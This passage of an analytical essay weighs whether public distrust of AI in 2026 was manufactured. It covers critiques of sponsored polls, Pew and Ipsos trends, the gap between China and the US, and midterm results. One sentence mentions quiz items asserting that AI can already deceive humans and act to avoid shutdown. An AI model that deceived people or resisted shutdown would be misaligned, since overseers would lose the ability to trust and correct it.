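The next day, Tyler Johnston published an article in Model Republic investigating who was behind the criticism of safety advocates. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for a long time and spiked straight after Coxon resigned.

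Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts connected with Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, the White House, and Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. He acknowledged that some of the heaviest posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known ties to the industry, and that a few critics were on the left and dismissed the warnings as industry hype. He also accepted that many well-funded groups were working hard to publicise AI risk and that the public should be sceptical of them too.

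The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political stake in AI took a prominent part in the backlash, but weaker evidence of coordination. Johnston searched for posts that made these attacks, so he could not compare the critics with everyone else discussing Coxon. He also did not run the same analysis on Coxon's supporters, who might have shared funders and phrases too. The spike proves little either, because a widely discussed resignation will produce a burst of similar posts whether or not anybody organises them.

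Johnston is not neutral. His publisher, The Midas Project, describes itself as a watchdog that monitors leading AI companies, and his article treats the growing support for AI safety as good news. If Coxon's scholarship is relevant, so is The Midas Project's funding. Johnston and Goertzel both start from real connections between people, add suggestive timing, and infer a plan. Johnston has far more data, but more posts of the same kind don't show that the connected people coordinated.

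| | On the record | Unnamed or secondhand sources | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alarm | Coxon's posts and interviews; Hubinger's reply; the executives' statements | The $20,159 scholarship; DEY.'s bookings for Coxon and Soares | Coxon joined the companies to change them; safety groups planned his resignation |
| The backlash | Trump's and Sacks's statements; thousands of critical posts, many from industry-linked accounts | The memo's authorship | Industry groups coordinated the posts |

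### Applying the four criteria

Whether Coxon had a hidden sponsor depends on facts that only he and DEY. can supply. If a safety organisation paid the firm to prepare his announcement, he did, and his denial was false. Most of the critics Johnston names have connections to the industry that anyone can look up, and a venture capitalist who attacks regulation under his own name is not hiding his interest. But Model Republic later identified influencers who were probably paid, and some of the articles they promoted attacked "AI doomers". Their campaigns had been running for more than a year, but nobody has shown that these campaigns account for the posts Johnston counted in September.

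Trump's use of "hoax" is the clearest case of misleading content on either side, since he accused people of lying about beliefs they seem to hold. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" is an opinion about a risk, and his audience could recognise it as one. There is no good evidence that either side faked support. The 173 million views don't measure support, because they include people who scrolled past and people who disagreed with him.

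Nobody stopped Coxon or Amodei from speaking, but the memo is still relevant to suppression because a government can harm a company more than a blogger can harm a researcher. Curi and Caputo report that investors worried about further attacks from Trump as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. Such worries might make other executives more careful about what they say, though there is no sign yet that they have.

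### Sincere warnings with professional help

Even if Pirate Wires is right about the interviews, a publicist who books Coxon on television has not given him his opinions. Altman and Amodei have communications departments, and nobody concludes from this that their posts are fake. A resigning employee has no such department, and a rule against getting help with the press would mostly protect his former employer.

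The help becomes a problem when it misleads the audience about the speaker, as with the for-profit colleges' student group. If DEY. and its clients planned Coxon's announcement with him, the public overestimated his independence, and his denial encouraged the mistake. That would not weaken his argument about AI, but it would give people less reason to believe that he decided to resign and went public entirely on his own.

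The executives' agreement makes it harder to believe that safety donors staged the whole alarm, because they would have needed the heads of four competing companies to cooperate. Two of the four are close to the safety movement, since Musk was once the Future of Life Institute's main donor and Anthropic funds Public First Action. It is much harder to explain why Altman would have cooperated, because his company's president is a leading donor to Leading the Future, whose allies were attacking the warnings Altman had just endorsed.

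Their agreement does support the other half of Sacks's charge, that the companies want rules that protect them. Leading companies could gain from a slowdown that also held back open-source competitors. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for the problem is not what a company would normally tell prospective shareholders, and Altman's clarification left OpenAI free to keep moving quickly. Commercial motives may well have shaped what the executives asked for, but the executives spoke under their own names about companies they are known to run, so the public could take those motives into account. Polls that month suggest that the events of September changed what people thought about AI. If so, much of the persuasion happened in public.

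## Checking whether the polls are slanted

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned, Politico published a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported this as fear, though people can see a moderate risk of something without being afraid of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stayed closer to what people had answered.

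Polls matter to the symmetry objection because a slanted poll can make a position look popular without anyone having to persuade the public. Both sides of the AI dispute have sponsored polls, and the same checks work on all of them.

### Reading a sponsored poll

1. Sponsor: Find out who paid, which may not be the firm that did the interviews. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page sheet of results from mid-September in which 76% of likely voters put safety ahead of innovation, names no sponsor. Its note on method closely matches the one in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which hints at the source but doesn't prove it.
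2. Wording: Read the whole question, because press releases tend to drop its conditions.
3. Answer options: Look for a middle option and for "not sure". Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the results sheet for a survey of 3,488 people, explains how Pew counts people who skip a question where it also offered "not sure".
4. Order: Check what people read or answered just before the question.
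5. Sample: A probability panel recruits people at random, while an opt-in panel consists of volunteers. Weighting can correct the balance of age or education, but not whatever else makes people volunteer. The margin of error covers only chance.
6. Missing results: Gaps in the question numbers can reveal that a sponsor left something out. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the sponsor ran a whole second poll and kept it private.

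### A worked example: TechNet's 75%

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, announced in November 2025 that 75% of voters wanted a single national policy on AI development. At the time, the industry was asking Congress for federal rules to replace state ones. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters from 22 to 24 November, and TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) gives the questions in full.

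Voters had to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". They had no "don't know" option, which 11% to 22% chose on the poll's other policy questions that offered it. The question also left out what the national policy would contain, so a voter who wanted Congress to prohibit superintelligence would have picked the same answer as one who wanted Congress to leave AI companies alone.

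TechNet asked this question twice. The first time, 71% of voters chose a national policy, having already considered whether a national standard would keep America competitive. They then answered about a dozen more questions, most of which suggested that conflicting state laws would hurt start-ups or help China. Only one gave the case for letting states lead. When TechNet asked again what voters preferred "after learning more", 75% chose a national policy, the figure TechNet used in its headline. But the extra arguments moved the result by only four points, so most of the slant probably came from the options voters were given.

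Another headline changed the meaning of a question. TechNet (2025) announced that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. The voters had agreed that these authorities might lack the necessary knowledge and should not set *national* security standards, which few people would expect local authorities to do. To its credit, TechNet seems to have published every question in this poll, since the question numbers run from 1 to 17 without a gap.

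In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, ran a poll that offered more choices than TechNet's. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 16% of likely voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them regulate it until Congress acts, and 20% would let them regulate it indefinitely. The two polls are compatible, because people can want one national law and still want state laws until they get it. A legislator who saw only TechNet's 75% might wrongly conclude that voters wanted state laws struck down at once.

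### Agreement bias, loaded premises and invented opinions

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, often because agreeing takes less effort than objecting. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed that smarter-than-human AI should wait until its developers can prove they control it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Its three agree-or-disagree statements got 82% to 86% support, while its eight questions about federal oversight in other formats got 59% to 78%. Some of the difference must come from the content, since one statement was in favor of an off switch, which is hard to oppose. TechNet used the same format for 11 statements. A pollster could measure the bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

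The poll that the Future of Life Institute released around the time of the Statement on Superintelligence shows a related problem. The polling firm Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), records that 52% of respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development. Heavily regulated development was that group's most popular option, so at least 52% must have supported it too, which means at least 4% supported both.

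A loaded premise is a claim inside the question that favours one answer. In June 2024, America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, told people that slowing AI development could make the Chinese Communist Party the world leader in AI. It then asked whether that or rapid development was the greater risk. More people chose the risk from China in both of the political groups it tracks. The AI Policy Institute loaded a question in the other direction that month by calling one option "careful", since few people would describe their own view as careless. Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the "careful controlled approach" over a race.

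News organisations with nothing to gain from the result can also write slanted questions. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports an Axios Harris poll that asked people to choose between getting AI right and rushing it at the risk of mistakes, and 77% chose getting it right.

Answers that people make up on the spot about something they haven't considered are often sensitive to small changes in wording. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes two questions on optimism about AI. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of respondents were optimistic, 39% were pessimistic and 29% were unsure. Asked about AI's "future development", 44% were optimistic and 41% were pessimistic. Superintelligence is less familiar than AI in general, so answers about it are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

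### Advocates, industry and pollsters with no stake

The best test for slant is to compare sponsored polls with polls on similar questions by pollsters who have no stake in the result. Gallup and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, provide several such comparisons.

| Subject | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | TechNet, November 2025, 1,978 registered voters | Pollsters with no stake |
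|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 56% more concerned than excited, 18% more excited | 55% optimistic that AI tools will have a positive impact on their lives | Quinnipiac University Poll: 53% expect more harm than good in daily life, 34% more good |
| Safety checks | 71% for mandatory testing before release, 13% against | No question | Gallup: 72% want independent experts to test systems. Quinnipiac University Poll: 86% for independent standards even if they slow development, 9% against |

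The advocates' poll found no more support for safety checks than the neutral polls did. TechNet's figure for optimism, however, is 21 points above Quinnipiac's. TechNet asked how optimistic people were about a positive impact, on a scale from "very" to "not at all", with no option for people who expected harm. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because in April 2025, seven months before TechNet's poll, Quinnipiac found that only 38% expected more good than harm.

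TechNet's questionnaire has no questions about whether AI development should slow down or how strict the rules should be, so its results can't contradict the majorities that advocates report, regardless of how carefully TechNet wrote it.

The Future of Life Institute's poll matters most here because it is about superintelligence. For the poll, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks, that supporters expected "enormous benefits", and that critics warned of "extreme risks". The description was reasonably balanced, though it mentioned plans that could "outmaneuver human organizations".

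The 64% that the institute published with the Statement combines 30% who thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI with about 34% who would accept it once it was safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) highlighted that only 5% supported the status quo, but that figure covered only people who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Bryson Gillette put support for continuing under current conditions at 16%, because it also counted people content with normal business processes. The higher figure is a fairer measure of support for the status quo, though still low.

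The institute also wrote that respondents "cite" replacement and extinction as top reasons not to build advanced AI, but respondents were rating reasons that the pollster had supplied. For superhuman AI, all six reasons scored between 61% and 66%, too close together to rank meaningfully. The finding that better-informed adults were more cautious is based on a 16-item Bryson Gillette quiz that counted "AI can already deceive humans" and "AI can already act to avoid shutdown" as correct. People who believe those things are more likely to worry, so the quiz partly selected for caution.

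Other polls partly support Adelstein's claim that the public has different fears from the donors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their concerns, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. This result is more credible because it is inconvenient for its sponsor. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by late September, about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control an extremely or very important aim for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

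Answers to questions about extinction itself vary widely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in late May and early June that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In September, Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". The events of September may explain some of the increase, but each question also set a lower threshold than the one before. Someone who doesn't think extinction is likely could still honestly tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned about it.

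### Slowing, pausing and prohibiting

The mildest question is whether AI is developing too fast. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center, 64% said it is (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Associated Press runs the center with a research institute at the University of Chicago, and the center uses a probability panel. The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 57% in a Blue Rose poll early in the year.

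Questions about a halt are stronger. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a question that began "Some experts have proposed", which makes the idea sound authoritative without mentioning that other experts object. In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress asked about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, the firm released the results the day after Coxon resigned, so his resignation is very unlikely to have caused them.

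| Poll | Date and sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Verasight | July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulation | 67% for, 16% against |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | Immediate pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64% for |
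| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same poll | Ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
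| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026, adults | Four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

In four polls by four sponsors, between 63% and 68% of people supported a halt when the pollster offered no milder restriction. Support fell to between 21% and 30% when people could choose regulation or a slower pace instead. So the options alone can change support for a halt by roughly 35 to 45 points. The AI Policy Institute's poll is the best evidence, because it found both 63% and 21% support among the same voters within two days. In that poll, support for a local ban on data centers fell less, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data center with AI safety rules.

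Most people favour caution under nearly every wording, but whether a majority supports prohibition depends on how the question is worded. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. An advocate who cites one of the 60-something results as a demand for a ban omits the option that most people seem to prefer. The AI Policy Institute is more credible for having published a result unfavourable to prohibition, although the institute itself argues for standards.

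None of these questions matches the Statement exactly. The AI Policy Institute asked about banning all AI more powerful than current systems, which someone could oppose while still wanting superintelligence prohibited. Data for Progress combined two measures, so we can't tell from its 68% how many people wanted the permanent ban. A poll could test support for the Statement more closely by asking people to choose between prohibiting superintelligence and permitting it under strict rules.

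Questions about falling behind China are the hardest test of majority support for caution. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April still wanted stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. In September, 60% of voters wanted to slow down for safety even if China got ahead, according to Hashim and colleagues. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March which was the bigger risk, limited regulation or strict rules that might let China lead. The result was much closer: 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% were unsure. The 2024 question that began with the Chinese Communist Party was the only one where more people opposed caution than supported it.

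The public buy-in test depends mainly on support for building superintelligence, which was only 16% in the Future of Life Institute's poll. Blue Rose found that 69% expected AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful, and 17% mostly beneficial. Different wording would have to raise the 16% or the 17% by more than 30 points to produce a bare majority. But the institute's poll suggests that the test could eventually be passed. If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the 34% whose objection was conditional might join the 16% in support. About 50% would then be in favour and 30% against, with the rest undecided.

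### Concern and priority

In January 2026, the pollster David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters, though AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. By September, Shor ranked it 22nd, about level with crime. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran came first for voters in October.

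Jain's poll measured both voters' concern about AI and the priority they gave it. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but still left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction was likely.

One explanation is that people don't fully believe their answer and gave it because a pollster asked. Another is that they believe it but see nothing to vote for. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. People may also think of extinction as distant, while the price of groceries affects them every week. The polls can't distinguish between these explanations, but the first would most weaken the answers as evidence of a settled view.

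However, a voter who dislikes the idea of superintelligence but rarely thinks about it has not given the strong support that the test requires for building it. The low priority voters give the issue does weaken the claim that the public is demanding a prohibition. It also weakens any assumption that today's answers would last through a national debate, and the same doubt would apply to a sudden majority in favour of building.

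It also makes the form of the test more important. A poll or referendum counts mild and passionate opinions equally. Legislators care more about opinions that decide elections, so if the test were a vote in Congress, they could approve superintelligence against the wishes of a large majority and lose few seats over it. That would give them more reason to listen to the super PACs, which can spend millions against them on other issues.

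## Checking opinion over time, across countries and at the ballot box

If advocates produced public opposition to AI, concern should have risen when they began spending heavily, and it should be higher in the countries where they spent most. People's fears should also resemble advocates' warnings. Finding these patterns wouldn't prove the claim, because other causes could produce them too, but a missing pattern counts against it.

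### Concern before and after the money

Pew has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the full series, and the table shows it alongside some of the main events.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Products and incidents | AI-risk advocacy |
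|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | Before ChatGPT | Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | OpenAI launches ChatGPT at the end of November | Mostly research and policy grants |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | Mass use of ChatGPT; GPT-4 | Two open letters, in March and May |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | AI answers appear in Google searches | Coefficient Giving commits $168m |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | Chatbots spread through schools and offices | Coefficient Giving commits $351m |
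| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | Data-center disputes; a firebomb attack on Sam Altman's house | National advertising from February; super PAC spending |

Nearly all of the increase in Pew's figure came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. After that, Coefficient doubled its commitments in a year and the Future of Life Institute started advertising nationally, but the figure stayed between 50% and 52%. Chance alone could explain changes that small.

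Americans were also fairly worried before advocates made much effort to reach them. In 2021, those who were mainly concerned already outnumbered those who were mainly excited by two to one. Even if advocates caused the entire increase since then, they would account for only 15 of the 52 percentage points.

The best objection is that donors' money could have shifted opinion all at once in spring 2023, when the two open letters received enormous press coverage. The letters cost very little to publish, but donors had spent years building the organisations behind them. Pew's figures can't rule this out, because GPT-4 was released and ChatGPT spread rapidly in the same few months.

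Surveys in other countries help a little. The polling company Ipsos regularly surveys people in about 30 countries about AI. Between late 2021 and mid-2023, the average share who said that AI products made them nervous rose by 12 percentage points, and Ipsos (2024) noted that the share rose in every country with figures for both dates. News of the letters also spread internationally, but hundreds of millions of people were trying ChatGPT for themselves, and many of them had probably never heard of the letters. ChatGPT seems more likely to be the main cause, though the letters may have influenced how some people interpreted it.

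The later campaigns may have had an effect even though measured concern stayed level after 2023. Industry was campaigning in the other direction, and concern might have faded as people got used to AI if nobody had kept warning them. Pew's question also doesn't measure how concerned people are. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The question is also about AI in daily life, so opposition to superintelligence could have grown without changing the results.

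Some other measures did change during the years of heavy spending. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Pew survey*. Park reports that concern has kept rising among young adults. They probably see more of the online creators whom both sides pay, but they are also looking for entry-level jobs. AI also rose in Blue Rose Research's ranking of voters' issues during 2026. Campaigns often make an issue more prominent without changing which side people take, so an effect of the spending is most plausible in this ranking. But the data-center disputes and Coxon's resignation could also have raised AI's position.

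When Sacks made his accusation in November 2025, Pew's figure had been flat for two years and most of the mass advertising had not begun. This timing is strong evidence against his version of the claim, in which donors' money created the distrust. Advocates may still have had a smaller effect in 2023, when they relied mainly on an argument published under their own names.

### The gap between China and the United States

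As his main evidence, Sacks said that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. He attributed the American figure to "propaganda money".

The figures come from Ipsos, which interviewed 23,685 adults online in 32 countries between 19 April and 3 May 2024 and asked whether "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Among Americans, 39% agreed, 41% disagreed and the rest were unsure, so most Americans did not disagree. The question was about products such as chatbots, and people could like those while opposing superintelligence.

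But the gap is older than the campaigns that Sacks blamed for it. Ipsos asked the same question for the World Economic Forum between 19 November and 3 December 2021 (World Economic Forum, *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds*, 2022). In China, 78% agreed (Adgully, *AI has more benefits than drawbacks believe 71% urban Indians*), compared with 35% in the United States (Eurasia Review, *Emerging Economies More Optimistic About Artificial Intelligence*). The gap was 43 points then, a year before ChatGPT, and 44 points in 2024, by which time Americans had become slightly more positive.

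| Country | More benefits than drawbacks, late 2021 | More benefits than drawbacks, 2024 | AI products make me nervous, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | 83% | 34% |
| Peru | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| United States | 35% | 39% | 64% |
| Canada | 32% | 40% | 63% |
| France | 31% | 41% | 49% |

People in other countries had similar doubts about AI without an American-style campaign. France and Canada were more sceptical than the United States in 2021, as were Belgium and the Netherlands in 2024. In a 25-country survey in 2025, Pew Research Center found that about half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited. Super PACs and the institute's television advertisements don't target Greeks or Brazilians. Sacks seems to have noticed the wider pattern, telling the World Economic Forum in January that "in Western countries, the AI optimism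 is a lot lower" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who attributes opposition to American donors also has to explain the scepticism in France and Belgium.

Answers to a different question in the same Ipsos survey fit the objection better. People were most likely to say that AI products made them nervous in Ireland, New Zealand, Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada. Between 63% and 67% said so in each of these countries, compared with at most 56% in any other country. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found the same English-speaking group in more recent surveys. Most AI-risk books, videos and articles are in English, so this is roughly what we would expect if they had an effect outside the countries where donors paid for them.

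The pattern would also appear if English-language news and films were gloomier about AI, or if people agreed more readily with the word "nervous" than with its translations. Ireland and New Zealand scored slightly higher than the United States, which suggests that spending aimed at American voters was not the main cause.

Several things besides advocacy could explain why people in China are so much more positive, including economic growth. For most of their lives, they have seen new technology arrive alongside rising incomes. Eurasia Review's summary of the 2021 survey notes that people in less developed economies were generally more optimistic about AI, including 76% in Saudi Arabia. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because Singapore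 and South Korea are rich and 66% of people in each saw more benefits than drawbacks. Both countries became rich quickly, within living memory, so their optimism is more consistent with growth than with high income.

Trust in government may also matter. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. People who expect their government to handle AI's drawbacks competently have less reason to dwell on them. Advocates may have caused some of this distrust, since they spend much of their time telling Americans that regulation is inadequate. But Americans distrusted the federal government long before AI policy existed.

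Censorship could raise the Chinese figure. China's government promotes AI as a national priority and controls the press, so people there may hear less criticism of the technology, and some may hesitate to criticise it to a stranger. Censorship can't account for most of the pattern, because 80% of people in Indonesia and 70% in Mexico also saw more benefits. But any effect it does have weakens Sacks's comparison, because he treats the Chinese figure as what people think when nobody has manipulated them, and suppressing the other side is one of the criteria for manufactured opinion.

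The samples also differ. Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about AI* (2022) warned that its online respondents in mainland China tend to be more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. These people are the most likely to benefit from AI, so a survey of the whole country would probably find a smaller gap, though nobody knows by how much.

Comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of advocacy, because China and the United States differ in all of these respects at once. They can only test whether advocacy is needed to explain the American figure, and similar figures in several other countries suggest that it isn't. Changes within countries suggest the same. Stanford HAI reports that between the first survey and 2025, the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. Safety donors spent more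 each year in that period, but opinion in these countries moved against them on this question.

### Do people fear what advocates warn about?

The Seismic Foundation found that existential risk ranked lowest among people's concerns, which supports Adelstein's view that the public and the donors have different fears. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that this held for every demographic group in Seismic's 2025 survey. If advertising about extinction had created the public's distrust, at least some groups should have ranked extinction higher.

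A poll from June 2026 found a closer match between the public's fears and the advocates'. GZERO Media (2026) reports that losing human control of advanced AI was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse, and that many respondents described AI that "takes control". The pollster, Public First, has no connection with Public First Action, according to GZERO Media. These results are compatible with Seismic's, because people can worry about losing control of AI without imagining that it kills everyone, and a fear can rank last on a list and still be common. Films about machines that take over are much older than AI-risk advocacy, so the match doesn't show where the fear came from.

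Advocates themselves sometimes compare turnout to show how little the risk of extinction motivates people. In February 2026, about 300 people attended a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. It was the group's largest protest so far. In the same period, a petition against a data center proposed for a small town in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures. The contrast is striking given the town's small population, but signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march.

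Comparing signatures with signatures and turnout with turnout gives a less clear result. The Statement on Superintelligence has far more signatures than the petition, although they came from all over the world. The Humans First demonstration against a data center in New Jersey was much smaller than the march in London. Turnout also depends on how well a group organises and how many people live nearby. These numbers are therefore weak evidence of what the public fears, though they do show that a local project can mobilise people who would probably never attend a protest about superintelligence.

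The objector has a good answer, which is that advocates have changed which harms they talk about. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, makes this point. The writer respects people who sincerely fear extinction, while strongly disagreeing with them, but objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI. On this view, the mismatch between the public's fears and the advocates' fears proves nothing, because advocates now talk about jobs, children and data centers to win support for a cause that is really about extinction.

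Some advocates describe their strategy in almost those terms. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that communicates AI risk to ordinary people, told Transformer that his main concern was existential risk but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy, who leads the left wing of Humans First, expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers, which he calls "symptoms" of unaccountable power. The institute's advertisements about work and family take the same approach. Others in the field dislike this strategy. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, worries that a popular movement would end up dropping existential risk altogether.

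After this change, a match between the public's fears and the advocates' messages is no longer good evidence that advocates caused the fears, since they would be choosing messages that already worked. The dates still help show which came first. In 2024, before the institute broadcast any advertisement about the pride of a hard day's work, Pew found that 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Advocates who study this fear and repeat it may strengthen it, but they didn't start it.

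Advocates may have attached a policy to a feeling that people already had, as Lippmann described. A parent who worries about chatbots and a worker who worries about layoffs could support many different laws. If both support prohibiting superintelligence, advocates probably had a lot to do with it, because few people would arrive at that proposal on their own. The evidence on content therefore counts much more against the claim that advocates created distrust of AI than against the claim that they shaped what the public wants done about it.

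### What voters did in 2026

Voting has consequences, so it should reveal more about what people care about than a poll does. But few of the ballots Americans cast in 2026 included a question about AI.

The most expensive test was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. The two super PAC networks spent more than $21 million on the race. By Stan's count, about $15 million of that went to supporting Bores, who came second.

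The candidate Leading the Future spent money to defeat lost the Democratic primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not rejected the idea, and the industry had not replaced an opponent with an ally. Public First's side lost despite spending nearly twice as much, which is evidence against the idea that safety money can simply buy support. However, this was only one primary, and voters had many other reasons to prefer one candidate.

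By 4 November, news organisations had called twelve competitive general election races in which AI or crypto groups had spent money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side these groups backed had lost nine of them. Most of that money came from crypto, and more than $64 million of it went into the Ohio Senate race, where Sherrod Brown won anyway. AI groups spent in nine of the twelve races, and they did not all have the same aims.

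| Race | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: about $4.1m for the Republican | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1m for the Republican | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
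| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Democrat |
| North Carolina District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for the Republican, in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Democrat |
| Colorado District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against the Republican. Chris Larsen's super PAC: $977,000 for the Democrat, in the primary | Democrat |
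| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for the Republican, in the primary | Republican |

At first glance, the safety side won. Leading the Future lost both of its races in the table, while Public First and its allies won three of their four. Stan reported that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

The candidates' parties explain the results better. Democrats won eleven of the twelve races that White counted, and in the twelfth a Republican senator beat an independent. A donor who backed every Democrat, regardless of their views on AI, would have done better than either network. Public First did well in Colorado because it opposed a Republican and badly in Alabama because it had supported one.

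The choice of races distorts a group's record even more. Fairshake, the crypto network, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats, according to Stan, so its overall win rate would be almost no evidence of what voters think of AI. The competitive races aren't a fair sample either, since a network may enter one because its candidate is in trouble.

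Many of the voters couldn't have been responding to AI, because the super PACs' advertisements often didn't mention it and few voters counted it among their main issues. South Carolina was a partial exception, since some voters heard the Democrat, Annie Andrews, call her opponent "Data Center Darline". Even there, nobody has separated the effect of the nickname from that of the national swing.

The local votes on data centers are better evidence, because the question itself was on the ballot. On the same day, voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 measures that would restrict data centers, Stan reported. A national swing towards one party would not easily produce such a lopsided result in places with such different politics.

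But a data center burdens its neighbours in ways a chatbot does not. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, and someone who uses AI every day could vote against a data center for any of those reasons. The places that voted also weren't typical, because a measure is much more likely to reach the ballot in a town where people are already angry, just as an industry group is more likely to enter a race it fears losing. A legislator therefore can't infer from the results what share of the country opposes data centers, let alone what share opposes superintelligence.

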